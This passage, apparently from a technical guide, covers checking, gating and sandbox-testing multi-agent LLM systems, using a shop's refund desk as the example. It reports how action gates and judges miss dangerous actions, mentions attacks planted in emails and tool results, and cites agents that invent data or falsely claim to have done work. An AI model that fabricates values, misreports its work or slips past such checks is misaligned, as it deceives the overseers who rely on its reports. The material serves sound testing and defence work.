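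Checking by a model from another family produced the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own answers resembled those they were judging. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves. One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

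The type of problem also mattered. Checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving it, but to check a fact, a model usually has to know it already. A model at the refund desk should therefore be more useful for comparing a receipt with an order than for judging whether a customer's account of a fault is plausible.

These were one-off questions, and the models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gains may not apply to larger models acting as agents. A later study, *Verification Mirage* (2026), supports the main finding on a different task. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each error was.

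*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models specifically to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at checking, including on solutions from another model. Such training won't help when the checker lacks a fact it needs, as in the 15 undetectable errors above.

The shop could use a model from a different developer to review the email reader's work, but it would have to try several. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was strict when checking coding work, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but more lenient on research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding but strict about facts and formatting in research. How a model reviews one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of how it will review refunds.

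Changing the form of the work can also help. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a mistake is easier to notice in a different form, as when a coding agent writes a web page and then inspects a screenshot of it, but he offers no measurements. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested a related idea by having models write two specifications in different formal languages rather than the same one. Shared errors fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

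None of this ensures that agents will act on a review. In the sepsis experiment, for example, reviewers did not restore safety. A reviewer has more effect if its verdict determines whether a plan or action can proceed.

### A model that controls the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that allows or blocks actions by the company's coding agent. Simple rules allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file. A separate model judges the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

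The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. At the refund desk, the same mistake would be treating approval of one refund as approval of another.

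The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a value or invented it. A rule that compares each value with the trace can check this, so the refund desk would benefit from having both the rule and the checker.

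Before a coordinator agent delegates a task to a second agent, the gate checks whether the user wanted the task, because the instruction will look to the second agent like a request from the user. The gate also reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back, in case something that agent read has misled it.

Human reviewers are not always safer than a model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the model stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose in the test environment than in their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the shop should be careful about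 how many claims it sends to one employee, because someone who has just approved 50 sound claims may not read the next one closely.

### Voting and trying again

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, studied repeated checking with regeneration. A model writes an answer, n checkers vote on it, and the system accepts it if at least k approve. Otherwise the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. If each checker approves a bad answer with probability a, independently, the chance that the answer passes is

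p = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n checkers. The same formula, with the approval rate for good answers, gives the chance that a good answer passes.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Individual checkers approved 20.6% of wrong answers and 72.9% of right ones. If six checkers review each answer and at least three must approve it, a wrong answer has about an 11% chance of passing and a right one 95%, so about 15.5% of accepted answers should be wrong. The measured figure was 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. The paper gives the threshold as four, but its predictions match its formula only for three. In a second experiment, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 22% of its answers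 to an attack, and checking reduced this to 3.2%.

By this formula, enough checkers could cut failures on the maths problem to one in a trillion for only 50 times the cost of a single answer. But the formula assumes that every bad answer is equally easy to catch. Suppose checkers approve 20% of bad answers on average, and an answer passes only if three checkers all approve it. If every bad answer has a 20% chance of approval from each checker, only 0.8% of bad answers pass. If every checker approves the same one in five bad answers, 20% pass, however many checkers there are. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. This raises the estimated cost of reaching one failure in a trillion to 109 times that of a single answer. Even this estimate is a very long extrapolation, because it is based on 100 answers to one problem.

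Regenerating an answer may not give a verifier an independent chance to catch an error. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) looked at eight answers to each of many maths prompts and found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on answers to the same prompt. The eight answers gave only as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent ones. At the refund desk, regeneration can fix a badly worded email to a customer, but not a wrong price in the case record, because each attempt starts from the same record.

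### What happens after a block

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how often agents recover from a block, using the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. They compared an agent working alone with a design that added a planner and a reviewer. The reviewer knew the policy and could reject an action up to three times per turn. The researchers counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rules on the way. Across 2,970 runs, which also included a design whose reviewer lacked the policy, safe successes were rare:

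| Model and task | Agent alone: all successes | Agent alone: safe successes | With planner and reviewer: all successes | With planner and reviewer: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The reviewed designs used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), although some of these went to the planner. On the retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the reviewer intercepted 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet hardly any runs succeeded safely, partly because a single miss makes a whole run unsafe. If a reviewer has a 94% chance of catching each risky action, independently of the others, it will catch all five in a short task 73% of the time, but all 20 in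 a longer task only 29% of the time. In 93.7% of retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B also used customer details that it had invented. The study recommends having a program check that every such detail came from an earlier lookup, much like the payee rule.

Allowing more turns did not solve the problem. In a separate set of retail runs, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, to as many as 80, brought no more improvement. Safe successes stayed close to zero throughout. GLM-4-9B did improve with more turns on the airline tasks. Working alone, it had succeeded in 14.7% of runs by turn 10 and 28.7% by turn 30.

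After a block, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in about 21% of airline runs. The agent working alone succeeded in only 22.7%, so the model's weakness, rather than the block, probably explains much of the failure. Across both models, runs with a rejection and no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time, though harder tasks may cause more of both. Each model also reviewed its own work, which is the weakest arrangement in the study by Lu and colleagues.

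Recovery was much better in the evacuation simulation, where a scripted planner could interpret each refusal. If the gate rejected a destination, the planner tried another, and if a permission was missing, the planner requested it. Without the gate, 77% of 400 runs broke a rule, and with it none did. Of the runs with a refusal, 80.5% still ended in an acceptable delivery. In most of the others, no acceptable destination existed.

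When the refund desk's gate blocks an action, its message should therefore include what would make the action acceptable, such as the approved amount. The gate also needs a limit on blocked attempts. Anthropic's gate hands over to a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Which check suits which contract

A rule is usually the better choice when the engineers can write a contract exactly, because it gives the same verdict every time and the agent's arguments cannot change that verdict. A model is more useful when checking the contract depends on what a text means. A model that reviews the email reader has to read text from strangers, so it should have no tools.

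| Requirement at the refund desk | Suitable check | What to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payments agent pays, and never more than the price | A gate rule on each call | Whether every tool that can move money goes through the gate |
| A recent approval covers the payment, including a human's for claims above $200 | A gate rule that reads the trace | Whether the trace records the time, the amount and who approved it |
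| No order receives two refunds | Rejection of duplicates by the payment service, plus a monitor on its ledger | Whether the service still rejects a duplicate days later |
| Work keeps moving | A monitor with a timer | Whether slow but normal cases raise the alarm |
| Customers' addresses stay inside the shop | A gate rule that searches the current links | Whether the map includes every link |
| The email reader passes on everything that matters | A reviewer from another model family that sees the original email | How many of the points that staff marked in past emails it misses |
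| Emails to customers are clear and considerate | Several checkers, with regeneration | Whether some bad emails win approval almost every time |

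## Testing the assembled system in simulation

The refund desk now has trained models, a proven protocol and an action gate, but nobody has yet run them together. The engineers can do this in a sandbox, a closed copy of the desk's surroundings in which the tools work but no real money or mail moves. They follow these steps:

1. Build the sandbox and fill it with realistic records.
2. Fix the configuration, so that every run tests the same desk.
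3. Choose the tasks and write down the acceptable outcomes of each.
4. Run each task many times, restoring the sandbox before every run.
5. Judge each run.
6. Trace each failure to the first step that went wrong, repair it and test again.

### Building the sandbox

In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built sandboxes around ten open-source agent applications to compare services that automatically attack agents. They kept the parts of each application that mattered to an attack and, where necessary, replaced outside services with copies that keep track of changes. For instance, an order from the trading agent changes the holdings in a simulated account, and the email agent works through an imitation of Gmail. For an online shop, they restored a snapshot of the store's data between runs so that one run's changes didn't affect the next. Resetting and inspecting the data requires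 administrative access, which the agents and attackers don't have.

The refund desk's copy of the payment service also needs to keep state between requests. It should keep a ledger, issue receipt numbers and reject a repeated order number, as the real service does. If it returned "success" for every request, the test would miss a double refund.

The records also have to be consistent with each other. If a test email mentions order 1042, the order database must contain that order, with a price, a delivery date and a payment. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which analyses 900 traces, reports that models often replace something missing with a plausible alternative. A policy checker that cannot find order 1042 might approve a refund on order 1024 instead. That would be a real weakness, but if the order was missing only because the engineers forgot to enter it, the failure would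 appear far more often in their tests than in the shop.

*AutoGym* (2026), a method for generating test environments, instructs its judge to look for environment failures, such as server errors, missing data and searches that return nothing, separately from the agent's own mistakes. The engineers can find many of these failures before any agent runs by writing a short script that performs each task correctly. If the script fails the test, the problem is in the sandbox or the test. They should count a run spoiled by the sandbox as invalid, neither a pass nor a failure. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues do not treat a time-out as evidence that an agent resisted an attack.

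### Fixing the configuration

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, defines an agent by its prompt, tools, model (including version and settings) and the code that controls its steps. The shop should record all of these for each agent, along with the policy text, the gate's rules and the sandbox snapshot. It should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, because the supplier might otherwise update the model without notice.

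Even a fixed configuration gives different results from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at software problems, half of them at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness in a model's choice of words. In two of the temperature-0 attempts at one problem, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code in one and to "check" the source in the other. The first attempt searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Small differences in rounding and in how a server groups requests are enough to make outputs diverge like this.

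### Which tests belong to which level

Some questions about the desk need only one agent, and others need all four:

| Level | What runs | Example | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The policy checker, with prepared case records | It handles claims made on days 29, 30 and 31 correctly | Whether it will receive the right facts |
| One handoff | The email reader and the coordinator | A request to stop using an old email address reaches the coordinator | Whether a later step overwrites it |
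| Whole desk | All four agents, the gate and the copied services | Two emails about one kettle lead to one refund and a clear reply | Which step caused a failure |

Tests of one agent take little time and computing power, so the engineers can run thousands of them and include inputs that the other agents rarely produce, such as a case record with two prices. A handoff test checks that one agent's output gives the next what it needs. Only whole-desk tests can reveal an unexpected problem between distant parts, such as the gate blocking a refund that the coordinator has already promised. When a whole-desk test fails, the engineers should add a smaller test that reproduces the fault, so that they can check the repair quickly.

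No accepted measure shows when a set of tests is complete. Huo and colleagues report that practitioners rely on judgement and hand-picked unusual cases. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, performance and recovery from failures. The refund desk can use its table of hazards to set a minimum of one whole-desk test per row.

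Each task needs a definite outcome to check. Zhou and colleagues start from a security policy, choose a specific way to break it, and write a program that detects the breach. In one scenario, the policy protects a customer's account and order information, and the attacker tries to make a shopping agent email this information to a seller. The program searches the outgoing mail for the customer's actual data.

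The four attack services tested on GreyZone each succeeded in only 21.0% to 25.4% of attempts, and together they broke the policy in 18 of the 46 scenarios. If such a service finds no policy violations, its attacks may therefore just have been too weak.

### Deciding whether a run passed

An oracle is whatever decides whether a run passed. For the customer with the cracked kettle, it could be a program that checks the sandbox after the run and requires:

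- exactly one payment in the ledger, for $40, on the right order and to the original card
- one email to the customer, sent to the right address
- a closed case with the receipt number
- no other change to any record

The last condition catches harm that nobody thought to list. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a convenient way to apply it. The evaluator replays a correct series of actions and compares the resulting database with the one the agents left. If the shop would accept either of two outcomes, such as a refund or a referral to a human, the engineers need a correct series of actions for each.

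The final state is stronger evidence than an agent's account of its work because the state is what affects the customer and the shop. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a page of reservation details, although it had not taken the snapshot it needed to read the page. It then put two "confirmed" trips in a real calendar. A judge that saw only the agent's report would have had little reason to doubt that report.

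A model acting as judge can be more accurate if it also sees the agent's tool calls. In the same evaluation, an agent wrote that it had attached a handbook to an email, but the judge noticed that the tool call contained no attachment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs its judge to trust tool results and database changes, and to check the agent's claims against them.

Judges still make mistakes. An agent in *AJ-Bench* (2026) had to find a mathematics paper and rename it, but it read 51 files and renamed none. The judge looked for the renamed file and correctly wrote that the agent had not created it. But the recorded verdict was a pass, perhaps because the judge ran out of tokens or the software read the wrong part of the judge's answer.

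Mistakes like these can change a study's conclusion. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared judges with direct checks of traces, using tools whose correct results were known. The judges ranked the models differently from the direct checks and made one large effect look five to nine times smaller. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that changing only the judge, with the same attacks and responses, can significantly alter the success rates produced by scanners such as garak, an open-source tool that attacks language models to find weaknesses. Garak's AgentBreaker module uses a model to judge whether each of an agent's responses indicates a successful attack on the agent's tools.

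Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the refund desk's good runs and wrongly passes 10% of its bad ones. If 2% of runs are bad, the judge will fail

0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.7%

of all runs. More than half of the reported failures are then false alarms. If staff have measured both error rates on runs they labelled themselves, they can recover the true rate:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

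This gives (4.7% − 3%) / 0.87, or 2%. When failures are rare, though, a small change in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the false alarm rate were 4% instead of 3%, the true rate would be only 0.8%. Staff would need to label a large number of runs to tell 3% from 4%, so it is usually easier to read every run that the judge fails and a sample of those it passes.

Database checks can also mislead if the expected answer is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that the stored answer contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks that could be verified. Someone other than the person who wrote the expected outcomes should therefore review them.

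A run can also reach the correct final state through a bad process. The desk might pay a valid $300 claim without the human approval that the policy requires, and the ledger would look the same as if a human had approved it. The oracle should therefore also apply the trace contracts. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, similarly checked both result and method when testing agents that analyse property prices. A program checked the average price in each borough, a model judged whether the statistical method was valid, and a run had to pass both checks.

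Some outcomes are free text, which a program can't check by exact comparison. *TACT-Bench* (2026) uses a model to decide whether two free-text database entries mean the same thing. To check the model, two people labelled 100 cases without seeing its verdicts. The refund desk needs this kind of comparison for the complaint field and its emails, but not for payment amounts.

### Finding the first bad step

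Suppose a customer has bought a kettle and a toaster and complains about the kettle. The email reader writes the toaster's order number into the case record. The policy checker finds a recent delivery and approves the claim, and the payments agent refunds the toaster. The ledger shows the mistake at the payment, but the payments agent followed the approval exactly.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that when a wrong but correctly formatted value reached a tool, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the right value. A check on the format would accept the toaster's order number, so the engineers need to compare the number with the product named in the email.

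They could ask a model to find the first bad step, but Huo and colleagues report that even leading models do this poorly on long traces. Models do better when software first checks every step against a list of constraints and gives them the results. At the refund desk, the step contracts and the links between claims and evidence can serve as that list.

To test this, the engineers can restore the sandbox to the moment before the suspect step, correct only that step and run the rest ten times. If the desk now refunds the kettle almost every time, they have found a cause. If it still often fails, something later is also wrong.

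Passing runs are worth reading too, because the email reader might have guessed correctly between the kettle and the toaster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that studying what agents did in their runs, and not just their pass rates, helped the institute's researchers guard against problems that would have undermined their claims about a model.

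### How many runs are enough

Suppose the desk handles 300 requests in the sandbox without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be less than 5%. With 3,000 runs and no failures, the bound is about 0.1%. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

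Whether 1% is low enough depends on the contract. If the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a year, a 1% failure rate means 200 failures. The shop might accept 200 slow replies but not 200 leaked addresses. Even after 3,000 runs without a leak, the system could still leak about 20 addresses a year.

A high success rate on single runs can also give a false impression of consistency. If the desk handles a certain kind of request correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it does so eight times in a row is

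0.9⁸ = 43%

so a shop that receives eight such requests a day would have at least one failure on most days.

Researchers often report two measures of repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a task passed c times in m runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c passes. A task that passed 9 times in 10 has a pass^2 of 36/45, or 80%. The score for a set of tasks is the average over all of them. For a program that engineers can test and rewrite before anyone uses it, pass@k may be a reasonable measure. The refund desk cannot try a payment five times and keep the best result, so it should use pass^k.

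### Why repeats cannot replace new tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software problems, solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. In five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

These figures also reflect how much the problems differ in difficulty. If each attempt at every problem had a 34.4% chance of success, the model would have solved about 88% of the problems at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. Another attempt at a problem it always solves adds almost no information about how it performs on the others.

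The same thing can happen at the refund desk. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write about gifts bought by someone else, and the desk always refunds the wrong person in these cases. A test with 300 different emails, drawn at random, would almost certainly include at least one of these. But if the engineers draw only 30 emails and run each ten times, they have a 21% chance of including no gift emails. All 300 runs would then pass, even though the desk fails 5% of customers. For failures that depend on the email, the 300 runs count as a sample of only 30, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

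Repeats are still necessary, because some failures occur in only a few runs of the same email. To estimate how the desk will do overall, the engineers should use many different emails with a few runs of each. For a serious hazard, such as two emails about one order, they should run the same task hundreds of times. The bound also applies only to emails like those in the sample, and emails written by a model playing a customer may be easier or harder than real ones.

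### Comparing two models

Suppose the shop wants to replace the model in the policy checker with a newer one. The engineers run the desk with each model on the same emails, starting from the same snapshot. They then need to know whether a difference in scores is real.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, loop code and temperature ten times on the same 500 problems. The score of a single combination varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points from its lowest run to its highest, so a new model that scored two points more on one run might be no better at all. They calculated how many runs each system needs:

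n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

- n is the number of runs for each system, where one run means one pass through all 500 problems.
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run.
- Δ is the difference that the test should detect.
- 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two systems takes 9 runs of each. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each, which would require 36,000 attempts at individual problems in total.

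Suppose the old model at the refund desk handles 90% of 200 test emails correctly. The standard deviation of its score on one pass is then at most 2.1 points. It is 2.1 if every email has the same chance of success, and lower if the failures come mainly from the same few emails. With σ at 2.1, detecting a change of 2 points takes 18 passes, or 3,600 runs, for each model. The result still applies only to those 200 emails, because more passes reduce the effect of the models' randomness but do not correct an unlucky choice of emails.

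The average also doesn't show which tasks changed. A new model could raise the score by three points by writing better replies, while also approving more claims that should go to a human. The engineers should therefore compare results for each contract separately and treat any second payment as a reason to stop, even if the average improves.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A team that changes its prompts every week cannot run thousands of tests after each change. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs of each kind of task. At $5 to $15 a run for complex tasks on leading models, one check of 50 kinds of task would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents a run.

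AgentAssay lowers the number of runs with a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The test weighs the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough. Suppose the old model handles 90% of requests correctly, and the shop wants to reject a new one that manages only 80%. The engineers keep a running score:

1. Start at 0, and draw a new email at random for each run.
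2. After a failure, add log(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, because failures are twice as likely at an 80% success rate.
3. After a pass, add log(0.80/0.90), or −0.12.
4. If the score reaches 2.89, reject the new model. If it falls to −2.25, accept it. Otherwise, run again.

These limits keep the chance of rejecting a model that is as good as the old one to about 5%, and the chance of accepting the worse one to about 10%. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept, and five failures in a row are enough to reject. If the new model's true rate is exactly 90% or exactly 80%, the test takes 55 to 60 runs on average, instead of about 100.

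If the money runs out before the score reaches either limit, Bhardwaj treats the verdict as inconclusive, a third result alongside pass and fail. An ordinary statistical test does not allow early stopping. If engineers checked the result after every run and stopped as soon as the new model looked worse, they would raise false alarms much more often than the 5% of the time they intended.

Bhardwaj measured a saving of 78% across three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and writing code), although the same paper elsewhere gives a figure of about 50%. The saving calculated for the refund desk is closer to the lower figure, but the saving depends on how clear the result is. If a new model never failed, the test would stop after 20 runs, a saving of 80%.

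AgentAssay also compares short numerical summaries of the traces, which record details such as which tools an agent used and in what pattern. These comparisons detected 86% of changes in behaviour in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. A change in behaviour may be an improvement, so someone still has to read the traces. Bhardwaj proposes reusing old traces for some tests at no cost. The shop can apply a new contract to old traces, but it cannot use them to learn how a new model will behave.

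Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the shop runs 50 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a desk that has not changed has a 92% chance of failing at least one. The engineers should therefore repeat any failed test with new runs before they act on it. A second problem arises when a team uses its test results to guide its changes, which Jackson and Khan call test contamination. The prompts gradually come to fit the test emails, and the score rises without any benefit to other customers. To avoid this, the shop can run one set of emails every night and keep another for deciding whether to release.

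### Forcing rare timings

The engineers can use a scripted scheduler to make a rare order of events happen in every run. This program sits between the agents and their tools, holds each message or tool call until a script releases it, and controls the sandbox's clock.

The simulation can replay a sequence that the model checker found, in which a delayed payment request can lead to a second refund. The desk now prevents this by putting the order number on every request. To recreate the sequence, the scheduler holds the first request, moves the clock past the agent's time limit, waits for a second request and releases both together. The oracle then counts the payments in the ledger.

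The script should wait for events, such as the second request, instead of fixed times, because a model may take two seconds to reply in one run and twenty in the next. If the agent passes the case to a human instead of retrying, the dangerous timing never occurs. The engineers should count such runs separately, because they don't test what happens when both requests arrive.

The engineers can also move the clock forward by a day and repeat the request, to see whether the payment service still rejects the duplicate. The result applies to the real service only if its supplier offers a test version with the same rules. A copy that the engineers wrote themselves will only reflect their assumptions about those rules.

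They can also search for bad timings that did not come up in a proof. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings. Only 18 of these have one agent pause once, partway through, while the other does all its work. These 18 are a good place to start, because one such pause can be enough to cause a failure. The policy checker can give an out-of-date approval if it pauses after looking up the order, and the agents can deadlock over the two locks if the payments agent pauses after locking the order. Running each of the 18 timings 20 times takes 360 runs.

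Forced runs show how often the desk fails when the timing occurs, and the shop also needs to know how often it will occur:

P(failure from this timing) = P(timing) × P(failure, given the timing)

If engineers force the timing that could cause a second payment in 300 sandbox runs and no second payment occurs, the chance of one under that timing is below about 1%. If the timing occurs in one request in 10,000, this fault should affect fewer than one request in a million. The one-in-10,000 figure has to come from the real payment service's logs, because the engineers chose the delays in the sandbox themselves.

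## Testing under conditions the system was not built for

The engineers chose the emails, delays and records in their sandbox and tuned the desk until it did well there, but live conditions will differ. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions engineers build and tune a system for and those it later runs in. An out-of-distribution test deliberately creates such a difference before release.

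### Where the shift comes from

In a multi-agent system, any of these can change:

| What changes | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A customer wants money back for one item in a bundle |
| Tools | The order database starts giving prices in cents, so a $40 kettle costs 4000 |
| Services | The payment service answers late or not at all |
| Text from outside | An email contains instructions aimed at the agents |
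| Models | The supplier retires the policy checker's model |
| Number of agents | The shop adds two email readers before Christmas |
| Partners | A customer's own agent writes the emails |

The change to cents would also defeat the action gate's price limit, because the gate reads the price from the same database.

Training does not remove the problem. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, changed the requests, tools, tool results and subject areas given to tool-using agents. Agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning both did worse, though by varying amounts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents can also cause a shift in conditions themselves, because their actions change the environment. For example, if customers learn which wording gets a refund approved, they will start to use it.

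Replacing an agent's model can change its decisions, though it is easy to mistake for a routine update. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona, memory and rules and ran 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated fields. Some replacements changed the agent's decisions a great deal and others did not. Every model's output stated that it followed the policy fully, so asking a new model whether it complies would reveal little.

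Switching to a stronger model can also make a system worse. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a leading model made several specialised agents perform worse, and recommends rerunning the whole test suite after any change of model. The suite should include cases that one model starts and another finishes. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), when Qwen3.5-27B continued from the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

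### Why partners are a special case

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. Let P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) be the chance that the system moves from state s to state s′ when agent i takes action a_i and the others take actions a_−i. The environment that agent i experiences is then

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) · π(a_−i | s), summed over all a_−i

where π(a_−i | s) is the chance that the others act that way. A new partner changes π, and so changes agent i's environment, even if every tool and database stays the same.

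Suppose the policy checker needs to ask the email reader about a missing detail in 20% of cases, and the reader answers wrongly 5% of the time. Wrong answers then affect 1% of cases. If a new reader answers wrongly 30% of the time, wrong answers affect 6% of cases, even though the checker is unchanged.

Partners who adapt are even harder to work with. In *NestRL* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 always succeeded with partners who worked in a fixed way. With unfamiliar partners who adapted to it, the agent succeeded 89% of the time when their capabilities matched its own, a drop that could be due to chance, but only 33% of the time when their capabilities differed from its own.

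Mixing different models in a team can also worsen coordination, although the evidence is thin. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three agents in a survival game in which some tasks require several agents to act together. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models earned 5.0% or 8.6% of the coordination reward, depending on which model had which role, while single-model teams of the three models earned 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8%.

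Five of the six mixed teams did slightly better at the rest of the game, and the researchers call these results initial evidence. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of two models playing the card game Hanabi scored between the weaker model's own teams and the stronger model's. This complicates the case for giving the refund desk a reviewer from another model family, which may catch more mistakes but work less smoothly with the other agents. The engineers have to measure both how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how well it works with the other agents.

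### Holding out whole categories and partners

The simplest out-of-distribution test withholds some conditions from the people who tune the system. Suppose the shop has 1,000 past emails of 20 kinds. If the engineers set aside 200 at random, almost every kind will appear in both groups, and the test will measure how well the desk handles familiar requests. If they instead set aside four whole kinds, such as gifts and bundles, they can see how the desk handles kinds of request that nobody tuned the prompts for.

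*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Each test scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules of a game) with a background population of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate, but the agents meet the background population only in the test.

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, brought this design to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how it worked:

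1. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams could change only the code around it.
2. The teams developed their agents on public versions of five social situations, such as haggling over the price of fruit or deciding whether to join a strike.
3. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 hidden scenarios, which changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners.
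4. In "visitor" scenarios, one submitted agent joined a group of background agents. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority.

Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the highest), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Persuasion, negotiation and following a convention each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that the entrants had fitted their code to those scenarios.

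The model is old and small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The hidden scenarios also reused the same five situations, and they changed the partners and the settings together, so any drop in score could come from either change. The design is more useful now than the results. If the shop moves its agents to a new model one at a time, it can test a visitor arrangement, with one new agent among three old ones, and a resident arrangement, with three new agents and one old one.

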